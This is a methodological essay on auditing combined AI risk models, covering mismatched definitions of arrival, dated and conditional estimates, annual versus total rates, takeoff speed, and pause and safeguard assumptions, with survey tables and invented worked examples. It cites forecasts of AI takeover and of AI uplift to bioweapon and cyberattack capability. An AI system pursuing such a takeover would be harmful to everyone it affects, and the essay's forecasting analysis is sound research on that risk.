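The right stage for a harm module depends on the harm. A stolen model that can design weapons is dangerous from the capability stage, whereas mass unemployment requires deployment. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base security measures on capability, and say that labour and education policy can be based on economic effects, which leave more time for observation. They also mention thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. Regulators can observe this amount comparatively easily, but it does not determine what a system can do.

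### One label with two meanings

Reading the definitions in a respected secondary source is not enough, because they can be inconsistent, as they are in Sarma and colleagues' report. The summary defines HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task. The chapter on definitions defines it as AI that does most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, following a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The next chapter, in a comparison between HLMI and FAOL, attributes this second definition to Grace and colleagues instead.

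The first meaning matches the survey's text, except that it leaves out cost. The second is a much lower bar. A machine that did 60% of professions as well as the average worker, at twice the price, would meet it but fall far short of HLMI in the survey's sense. If a harm module's author takes the definition from one chapter and the date of 2047 from another, the module will use 2047 as the arrival date for AI that can do most professions. But researchers who expect machines to beat humans at every task by then presumably expect this lesser ability sooner.

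Sarma and colleagues also write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording excludes deployment because it concerns machines that people could build. A reader relying on the report would place the FAOL date at the deployment stage and might take the difference between the two dates as a measure of how slowly firms adopt AI, which respondents had been told to ignore. The report similarly gives Cotra's median of about 2050 as the arrival of AGI, although her study's title refers to transformative AI.

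The report states that large language models did most of its drafting. The RAND team lists inconsistent terminology and confusion between distinct concepts among the errors it found and corrected in the drafts. These cases remained after a deliberate search for such errors, which suggests that an auditor should go back to the original question for every definition.

### How far apart the dates are

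The survey's two definitions have produced very different medians in every round. Grace and colleagues give the figures up to 2023. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The figures for that round come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey round | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Difference |
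|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. A harder definition does not explain the difference. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know its cause, but suggest that respondents may not see the two events as closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that machines would take over last.

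Forecast dates can depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. A gap of that size between two modules' dates may therefore come entirely from the form of the question.

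A modeller who finds such a gap should treat both sets of answers as uncertain measurements of one event. Inventing a conversion from HLMI to FAOL would be a mistake, because the two terms may not describe different events. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published on the website of the survey's organisers, AI Impacts, takes this approach. It combines the answers into a single forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations", with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is very wide, but it reflects the evidence better than whichever median suits the rest of the model.

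The forecasts for Metaculus's two questions differ by much less, although the questions describe distinct events. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. That four-year gap is still large enough to matter to a module about how long defenders have to prepare, and an interface record that cites only "the Metaculus AGI date" doesn't identify which question the date comes from.

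Under a loose enough definition, the event may already have happened. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article from Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of respondents said that such a system existed. The poll is too small to settle anything about AI, but a modeler who combined the other respondents' arrival forecasts with a module that treats arrival as a future event would first have to decide how to handle that 22%.

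### The harm end of the chain

The event at the end of the chain also needs a definition, and its wording varies even more between sources. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also asked about the long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five possible outcomes. The 2023 results were as follows.

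| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI, assuming that it exists, has extremely bad effects in the long run | 5% | 38% |

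The general wording covers extinction from any AI advance, including through loss of control, so the probability for the control wording cannot be higher. Yet its median was twice as high. Each group saw only one question, so no respondent contradicted themselves, and mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Modellers who subtract the control figure from the general one to find the risk from misuse would get a negative number. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the median for the general wording rose from 5% to 10%. A model that used the 2023 median for the control wording and the 2024 median for the general wording would therefore have two equal figures, which would hide the inconsistency.

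Only the last question in the table assumes that HLMI will exist, so a modeller can multiply its answer by the probability that HLMI ever arrives, as the chain rule requires. The answers to the first three questions already include the respondent's doubts about whether powerful AI will come, so multiplying them by a probability of arrival would count those doubts twice.

Other sources consider harms on a different scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continued. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so one very expensive computer failure could qualify without killing anyone. In a tournament that Grace and colleagues cite,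 Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

Press reports can change the event again. Gizmodo described the 2023 survey as giving a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. The survey's question about control had a median answer of 10% and covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary above the article changes this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Critics have also objected to the survey's own wording, for example in Scientific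 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Estimates can be misread even when everyone agrees on the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about its panel of AI experts, originally gave 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to events. The institute corrected the text after a critic writing as titotal pointed this out. If 23% of the panel were certain to choose the rapid scenario and the other 77% were certain to choose a different one, the average estimate would be 23%, although the rapid scenario would have no chance of winning a majority.

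### Comparing two definitions

The comparison itself needs no special software, and one person can do most of it in an afternoon:

1. Copy both definitions word for word from their original sources and set them side by side.
2. Mark every difference. The usual ones are the range of tasks, the place of physical work, the human standard (typical worker, expert or everyone), cost, whether one system must do everything, and the stage.
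3. Look for a future that satisfies the first definition and fails the second. Then look for one that satisfies the second and fails the first.
4. Classify the pair from the results, and estimate the quantity that neither author supplied.

If step 3 produces no example in either direction, the events are the same. If it produces examples in one direction only, one event contains the other. For example, a future with HLMI in the survey's sense must also have Exceptional AGI, but a future with Exceptional AGI may lack capable robots. The assembler then needs the probability of the narrower event given the broader one, and an estimate of the harm in futures that reach only the broader one.

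Two events overlap if they can happen together or separately, as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and transformative AI (TAI) can. HLMI might exist in one laboratory while the economy grows at its usual rate, and AI without capable robots might still transform the economy. Whoever combines the modules needs a probability and a risk for HLMI alone, TAI alone, and both together.

When one event comes before the other, as the automated coder presumably comes before HLMI, adding a deadline makes this a case of containment. Every future with HLMI by 2035 also has an automated coder by 2035, but some futures have only the coder by then. The missing quantity is the probability that HLMI arrives by 2035 given that the coder does, which is higher if the coder arrives in 2027 than in 2034. Further problems with dates and rates arise when risk changes with the arrival year.

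The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. In half of those futures, AI also transforms the economy by 2035, which the model counts as TAI. A safety researcher estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe with TAI. If HLMI exists without TAI, perhaps because few firms have adopted it, the risk is 2%. For simplicity, suppose that TAI cannot arrive without HLMI and futures without HLMI carry no risk from AI.

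An assembler who takes the two specialists' headline figures will make the chain-rule error described earlier and report 50% × 10% = 5%. A more careful assembler may notice that the safety researcher meant TAI, calculate its probability as 50% × 50% = 25%, and report 25% × 10% = 2.5%. That is the correct probability of catastrophe with TAI, but it omits the other futures with HLMI, where the risk is lower but still present. The consistent calculation includes both:

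P(catastrophe) = 50% × (50% × 10% + 50% × 2%) = 3%.

The first answer is too high by two thirds and the second too low by a sixth. The correct figure also depends on the chance of TAI given HLMI and the risk without TAI. The simplest way to get the chance of TAI given HLMI is to ask the forecasters directly, using the safety researcher's definition of TAI. If they can only narrow it to between 20% and 80%, the assembler should report the resulting range of 1.8% to 4.2%.

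The assumption that TAI requires HLMI also needs checking. Suppose that in another 4% of futures, AI confined to office work transforms the economy by 2035 without HLMI, and the risk is again 10%. These futures add 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, bringing it to 3.4%. A calculation that starts from the probability of HLMI alone would omit them.

### How much disagreement definitions explain

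Some forecasters believe, with good reason, that most disagreement about timelines would disappear if everyone used the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues agree that much apparent disagreement reflects different definitions, and the example of the computer scientist and the economist shows that two people can differ by fifteen years without contradicting each other. Sarma and colleagues also describe exercises held in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had.

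But Sarma and colleagues also conclude that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. Their report is a review of published forecasts, which they say is not systematic, and it does not measure how much of the disagreement each cause explains. It cites more direct evidence from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. It is clear what counts as solving one of these problems, so different definitions can hardly explain such a wide spread.

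Even modules that define transformative AI the same way can disagree about what will happen. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes differing forecasts of AI's effect on work to factors such as the speed of progress, the pace of adoption, and how far AI can replace human workers. Changing a definition cannot resolve these differences and may hide them.

For any pair of forecasters, asking both to date the same event separates differences in definition from real disagreement. Suppose one expects HLMI in 2035 and the other expects TAI in 2050, and the second then gives a date for HLMI too. If that date is 2036, almost all of the fifteen-year difference came from the definitions. If it is 2048, thirteen years of real disagreement remain, and the assembler must decide whether to pool the two forecasts or report them separately.

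## Checking that modules use the same dates and rates

Two modules can use the same definition of arrival and still make different assumptions about time. A forecaster gives a probability for every year, but a safety researcher often gives a single undated risk figure. The researcher may have assumed a particular arrival year, or made the estimate before the current generation of AI existed. The figure may be an annual risk that whoever combines the modules mistakes for a total. The two specialists may also expect AI to improve at different speeds after it arrives.

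### One risk figure for every arrival year

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster divides the years to 2050 into three periods, and a safety researcher estimates the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives in each one. The researcher expects the risk to be lower if AI arrives later, because safety research, regulation and defences will have had longer to develop.

| Period | Probability of arrival | Risk of catastrophe given arrival | Product |
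|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Not by 2050 | 20% | Not counted | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.5% |

The consistent total comes from applying the chain rule to each period and adding the results. If the risk module contains only one figure, and its experts pictured the 2040s when they gave it, the assembler multiplies 5% by the 80% chance of arrival by 2050 and reports 4%, about a third of the consistent total. If the experts had pictured the late 2020s, the assembler would have reported 16%. In both cases the experts' figure is correct for the years they had in mind.

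Experts who gave their estimates some time ago could easily have pictured the wrong decade. The median year for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. A researcher who in 2022 estimated the danger from HLMI may have been imagining a world nearly forty years away, and that estimate may now be used in a model whose timeline puts most of the probability much sooner.

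The risk module needs a separate figure for each period, because a single average can become wrong when the arrival forecast changes. The average of the three risks, weighted by the probability of arrival in each period, is 11.5% ÷ 80%, or about 14.4%, which gives the right total under the current forecast. If the forecaster revises the three arrival probabilities to 20%, 40% and 20%, the consistent total falls to 4% + 4% + 1% = 9%. A module with only the average still gives 11.5%, because the chance of arrival by 2050 is still 80%.

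An auditor can usually find out which year the experts had in mind by asking them. If they are no longer available, their written reasons may mention an AI model, law or defence that dates the estimate. For a new estimate, the simplest approach is to ask experts for the risk given arrival in each of two widely separated years, such as 2028 and 2045. An expert who gives the same answer for both should explain why the date makes no difference. Asking about every period would be more thorough, but a chain of six conditional probabilities would require eighteen questions to cover three periods. Interpolating between two dates takes less of the experts' time, though it assumes that the risk changes smoothly.

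### Estimates made for an earlier generation of AI

Some estimates state the year they apply to and are still out of date. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants also estimated how this probability would change if AI reached certain abilities, or if companies and governments introduced safeguards.

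The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median participant did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

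The baseline of 0.3% therefore describes a 2028 in which AI probably hasn't passed the test. Using it in a model of today's risk means using an assumption about AI that was already out of date when the study came out. The 1.5% figure seems a better choice because its condition has been met. It is five times as large, so the choice between them affects the result more than most refinements elsewhere in the model.

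Some evidence weighs against simply switching to the higher figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists that the same institute ran after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of the novices who could use AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 65 respondents who answered the survey again, the median estimate fell to 0.2%.

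The two panels had different members, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result, so the comparison is rough. Still, the second panel, asked after the threshold had been crossed, gave an estimate far from 1.5%. Experts who learn that AI has passed a test years early may also change their opinion of how much the test reveals about danger. The best remedy is to ask the experts again and, until then, to report both figures with their conditions.

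The novices in the trial used AI models available in summer 2025. Respondents expected the success rate with AI to be 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. A modeller who uses the 0.2% figure should therefore record that it is based on evidence about AI models from summer 2025.

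### When a benchmark stops measuring progress

One way to keep a risk estimate current is to link it to a benchmark. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine types of cyberattack. It measures AI ability with Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how different benchmark scores would change the method's four factors for one of the nine types of attack. The researchers also used AI models to imitate experts and estimate many more parameters. An evaluator can test a new AI system on the benchmarks and get the corresponding risk from the risk model without interviewing experts again.

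This works only while better systems still score higher on the benchmark. A benchmark saturates when AI can do essentially all of its tasks. Suppose one system completes every Cybench exercise in 2026, and another completes every exercise in 2028 but can also break into networks that the first could not. Both get the top score, so the risk model estimates the same harm for each. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which may be less time than a team needs to build a risk model, have it reviewed and persuade a regulator to use it.

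Murray and colleagues estimate harm both for the best AI at the time of their experiments and for AI that saturates the benchmarks. In seven of the nine cases, the best AI at the time raised the estimated harm above the level without AI, and saturation raised it significantly further. Once AI has saturated the benchmarks, the saturation estimate is best read as a minimum, provided that more capable systems are at least as useful to attackers. This estimate is also uncertain, because the experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder.

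Newer data can also create a mismatch. The researchers estimated the baseline, the harm with little or no AI, partly from threat reports and past cases. If a modeller updated it with attacks from a year when criminals already used AI widely, the baseline would include part of AI's effect. Multiplying it by the experts' estimates of that effect would then count that part twice. The baseline should keep its earlier date unless someone can separate out the attacks that used AI.

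### Annual rates and totals

Many risk estimates are probabilities per year, and others are probabilities over a decade or a century. If the probability of a catastrophe is r in each year, the probability of at least one in n years is

total = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

A risk of 2% a year comes to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, over ten years. An assembler who reads the 2% as the total for the decade understates the risk by a factor of nine. The opposite error is larger in absolute terms. If the module's figure is a ten-year total of 18% and the assembler applies it every year, the result for the decade is about 86%.

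The rate error is easy to miss in a combined model because both the correct and incorrect answers look reasonable. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of arriving, and that a harm module gives a 2% risk of catastrophe in each of the ten years after arrival, or 18.3% over the decade. The correct probability of catastrophe is 80% × 18.3%, or about 14.6%. Using the annual rate by mistake gives 80% × 2%, or 1.6%, and someone who expected AI risk to be small might see no reason to check that figure.

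The assembler must also decide how many years an annual rate applies to. Suppose that the model runs to the end of 2050 and the rate stays at 2% for as long as the AI exists. The total risk is about 36% if AI arrives at the start of 2029, which leaves 22 years of exposure, and about 10% if it arrives at the start of 2046, which leaves five. The second total is lower only because it covers fewer years, so a modeller who reduced it again for that reason would count the same effect twice.

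A constant rate is often a poor assumption, and a forecast with several deadlines can show this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts superforecasters' predictions about pandemics into annual risks. For a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. These imply average risks of 0.04% a year until 2030, 0.06% a year from then until 2050, and 0.05% a year afterwards. A modeller who had only the 2100 figure and spread it evenly would get about 0.37% by 2030, nearly 50% more than the superforecasters predicted.

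Expected damage, unlike a probability, can be added across years. The cyberattack models return expected economic damage per year, and attacks can happen repeatedly, so $1 billion a year comes to $10 billion over ten years. The biological study instead gives the probability of at least one epidemic in 2028. Over ten years, its baseline estimate becomes about 3% and its higher estimate about 14%, but only if the risk in each of the other nine years is the same as in 2028. The participants weren't asked about those years, so this is the modeller's assumption and should be recorded.

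### Speed of progress after arrival

Two modules can agree on the arrival year and still disagree about what AI can do three years later. The best-documented case is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its five supporting research appendices include a timelines forecast and a forecast of takeoff, the progress from an early milestone to superintelligence.

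The timelines forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that programs as well as the best human coders but much faster, and can run in many copies at once. The takeoff forecast started from that milestone. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares these forecasts with their replacement, the forecasters estimated how long each step towards superintelligence would take the current human researchers without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. They assumed no growth in computing power during takeoff.

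On this description, neither the human research time nor the supply of computing power depends on when the superhuman coder arrives. A company that reached the milestone in 2032 would probably have far more computing power than one that reached it in 2027, but the takeoff forecast would be the same for both. The story also describes an earlier arrival than its authors thought most likely, since none of them gave 2027 as their median year. A harm module based on the story's events would therefore apply only to an early arrival.

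### Mismatches inside the AI 2027 timeline

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist titotal examined the code behind the timelines forecast and found problems even within this one component. The forecast relied on data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, known as its time horizon. A time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability, for example, means that AI succeeds in 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

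One version of the forecast assumed that the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time. Adding up all the doublings gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its initial length. titotal mentions a reader who changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median arrival date of 2035. The assumption about the rate of progress had largely replaced the evidence about where AI stood.

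The forecasters' preferred method had several steps. They estimated when AI would reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, then extended the time horizon from that date and added time for the abilities that would still be missing. titotal found that these steps did not fit together:

- The written forecast fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.
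- The forecasters put the doubling time at about three months when AI reached the RE-Bench level. A later step also used three months, although about eight more doublings would have happened by then. In the accelerating version of the forecast, these would have reduced the doubling time to about 1.2 months.
- The version with a constant doubling time used the same three months, even though the forecasters' estimate for 2025 was 4.5 months. The rate therefore changed once, before the supposedly constant period began.
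- When titotal ran the formula for AI's effect on research speed back to 2022, it implied that AI progress was now about 66% faster than it had been then. One of the forecasters had separately estimated a gain of 3–30%.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several mistakes and awarded titotal $500, but he defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median date, then edited the reply to say that it might. He also conceded that the forecast might not need the RE-Bench step, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon data. The mismatch arose because the forecast incorporated the newer data but kept the step that the data made unnecessary.

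### Joining timelines and takeoff

The AI Futures Project combined timelines and takeoff in one model in December 2025. The same formulas now cover the period before full automation of coding, the automation of research judgement, and the rise to superintelligence. Computing power and the number of researchers change over time, so takeoff depends on when it begins.

With median parameters, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew at an accelerating rate, or in September 2028 if it grew at a constant rate. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years between the earliest date and the new one to a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements would not become harder to find, which the group says it had not realised. The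 rest of the gap comes from updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a new allowance for the computing power that experiments need. Changes to the model altered the group's forecast more than new evidence about AI did, so a new forecast date doesn't show that the world has changed.

In the unified model, very rapid takeoff is also more likely when the superhuman coder arrives early, a connection that separate forecasts would miss. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, with median parameters, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the unified model, 17% of all simulations accelerate at least that sharply, but the share is 35% among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Someone who combined arrival dates and takeoff speeds from separate tables would use 17% for every arrival year, and would underestimate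 the chance of very rapid progress by about half in the futures that leave the least time to prepare.

The direction of this connection is uncertain. In the model, some parameters speed up progress both before and after the milestone, which links early arrival to fast takeoff. Kokotajlo doubts this link, because if AI arrived later, much more computing power would already exist and AI might therefore improve extremely quickly. If he is right, the falling risks in the invented example above could be wrong too, because later arrival would give defenders longer to prepare but less time to respond once takeoff began.

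Even a unified model's outputs can become inconsistent when they are adjusted separately. Lifland adjusts his results for factors the model leaves out, moving the median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and raising the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%. These corrections are reasonable, but multiplying the adjusted figures treats the date of automated coding and the speed of later progress as unrelated. A harm module should instead take both from the same simulation, with any adjustments applied to the simulations as a set.

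### Putting dates on every parameter

All four timing mismatches become easier to see if every parameter in the combined model carries three pieces of information:

- The as-of date is when the experts answered or the data ended. It can be much earlier than the publication date, as it was for AI Impacts' latest survey.
- The period is the time that the number covers, such as the year 2028 or the ten years after arrival.
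- The conditioning date is when the assumed condition holds, such as the year AI arrives. If the condition is a generation of AI, the date is when those systems were current.

The auditor then sorts the parameters by as-of date. The table does this for a set of estimates that someone might try to combine.

| Parameter | As-of date | Period | Conditioning date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' median year for HLMI | December 2024 | Open-ended | None |
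| Epidemic risk of 1.5%, from Williams and colleagues | Before April 2025 | The year 2028 | AI passes the virology test in early 2026 |
| Novices' success with AI, from Parry and colleagues | Summer 2025 | Eight weeks | AI models of summer 2025 |
| Cyberattack damage, from Murray and colleagues | 2025 | One year | Best AI in 2025, or saturation of the benchmarks |
| Takeoff speed, from the AI Futures Project | December 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence | The arrival year in each simulation |

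The auditor starts with the oldest entry and looks for events since its as-of date that could have changed the estimate. For the epidemic estimates, these include o3's test result and the laboratory trial. The auditor then sorts the entries by conditioning date and checks every pair of parameters that the model multiplies. The epidemic risk is conditional on AI passing a test in early 2026, so it cannot be multiplied by the probability that HLMI arrives in the 2040s. Finally, the auditor converts rates and totals to a common period and writes down any assumption about years that the original experts did not consider.

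The auditor can do this in a spreadsheet, but there is no standard procedure for keeping it up to date. Jackson and colleagues list how to track assumptions as an open question in AI risk modelling, and argue that progress will require institutions that can maintain and update the models. A fixed review date offers little protection, because AI can pass a test five years earlier than expected. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reassess their plans when observable events occur, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. A modeller can do the same for each parameter. For example, they could review the epidemic estimate when AI passes the virology test or results from a new laboratory trial come out, and the cyberattack estimate when AI can do nearly all of the Cybench tasks.

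## Checking that modules describe the same world

Two modules can use the same event and the same dates and still describe futures that cannot both happen. Pauses in AI development are a current example. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's dates for the automated coder, now defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These dates are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". But that summer, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026.

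A module's world state is the set of background conditions it assumes. The forecasters assume no deliberate slowdown. If a safety researcher assumes there will be one, the combined result of their two modules will describe neither future.

### Multiplying a fast timeline by a cautious risk estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments or companies slow AI development substantially. The table gives the forecast and the risk estimate for each case.

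| | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2030 | 60% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, given arrival by 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| Arrival by 2030 followed by catastrophe | 30% | 2% |

The consistent estimate is 16%, the average of 30% without a slowdown and 2% with one. If the forecaster assumed no slowdown and the safety researcher assumed one, the model gives 60% × 10% = 6%. In the model, AI then arrives as early as it would without a slowdown but is as safe as it would be with one. If their assumptions are reversed, the model gives 20% × 50% = 10%, which is also too low.

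A pause of a few weeks hardly matters to a forecast that is uncertain by years, so the events of 2026 do not invalidate the AI Futures Project's dates. The problem is with risk estimates that are low because they assume a long slowdown. In December 2026, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" and who, on Lifland's reading, believes that careful choices within one country could make the risk very small. Lifland's way of reducing the risk would delay AI by years, while Amodei's might delay it much less, so a modeller who borrows either risk estimate needs the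 timeline that goes with it.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, although his group's forecasts assume that nobody does. This is consistent, because a forecast of what happens without a pause can be part of the argument for one. But readers cannot infer a forecast's conditions from the forecasters' policy views. The August update presents its condition as a clarification, so an auditor should ask whether it also applies to dates published earlier. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in April.

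Debate since October has made such conditions more important. In November, after a new report from METR, the AI Futures Project updated its timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagreed with the group about full automation of AI research in 2027, which he thought somewhat less than 50% likely. He also noted that timelines become longer if companies or governments limit the pace. The same month Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts that risk at about a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. According to his interviewer's summary, quoted in thezvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he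 also sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, on the current trajectory and "absent any slowing down".

Christiano's two figures both assume that nobody slows down, so a modeller could multiply them and get about 17%. On that assumption, this would be a rough probability that superintelligence arrives within a year and then takes over, if the even odds of takeover also apply to such an early arrival. It is not his estimate of what will happen, since he hopes that people will do better. He considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but the summaries give no number for that case, so a modeller who needs one has to ask him or supply it separately.

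### The conditions that most often differ

Six conditions cause most of the trouble in AI risk models, because each can change an estimate substantially and authors often leave them unstated.

- **Safeguards.** These are the filters, refusals and access controls that stop AI from helping attackers. An author may assume that they are on, off, or on only for ordinary customers.
- **Defenders.** Banks, hospitals and software companies may keep their present protection or improve it, perhaps with AI of their own.
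- **Attackers.** Their number and skill both matter. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Their results show no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so an assembler cannot guess which way a wrong assumption about skill will move the answer. Their experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success.
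- **Regulation and pauses.** The relevant details are who slows down, for how long, and whether rivals abroad do the same.
- **Investment.** One of Lifland and colleagues' new methods bases the forecast partly on AI companies' revenue. If companies held back their strongest models for safety reasons, revenue might grow more slowly than ability, and the method could then mistake caution for slow technical progress.
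- **Economic growth.** Growth affects how much companies can spend on AI, how much defenders can spend on security, and how much there is to lose.

The conditions also depend on one another. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A harm module that relies on OpenAI's safeguards therefore contains an assumption about OpenAI's competitors, even if its author never considered them.

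### Safeguards counted twice

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 40% of the time if the attacker uses an AI model without safeguards and 20% of the time if the safeguards are on. The capability module is based on tests with safeguards on, so it passes 20% to the harm module. The harm module is designed to take the rate for the unprotected model and halve it to allow for safeguards. The combined risk model therefore gives a success rate of 10%, half the correct figure.

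The opposite mistake is also possible. If each author leaves the safeguards to the other, the model gives 40%, twice the correct figure.

Applying a reduction twice is correct if there are two separate safeguards. The AI company's filter might halve the success rate, and the target's own security might then stop half of the attacks that got past the filter. Each author should therefore name the safeguard rather than just record "safeguards included". Even with two safeguards, the answer is 10% only if the target's security works as well against attackers who beat the filter as against the rest, but attackers who beat one defence are probably better than average at beating another.

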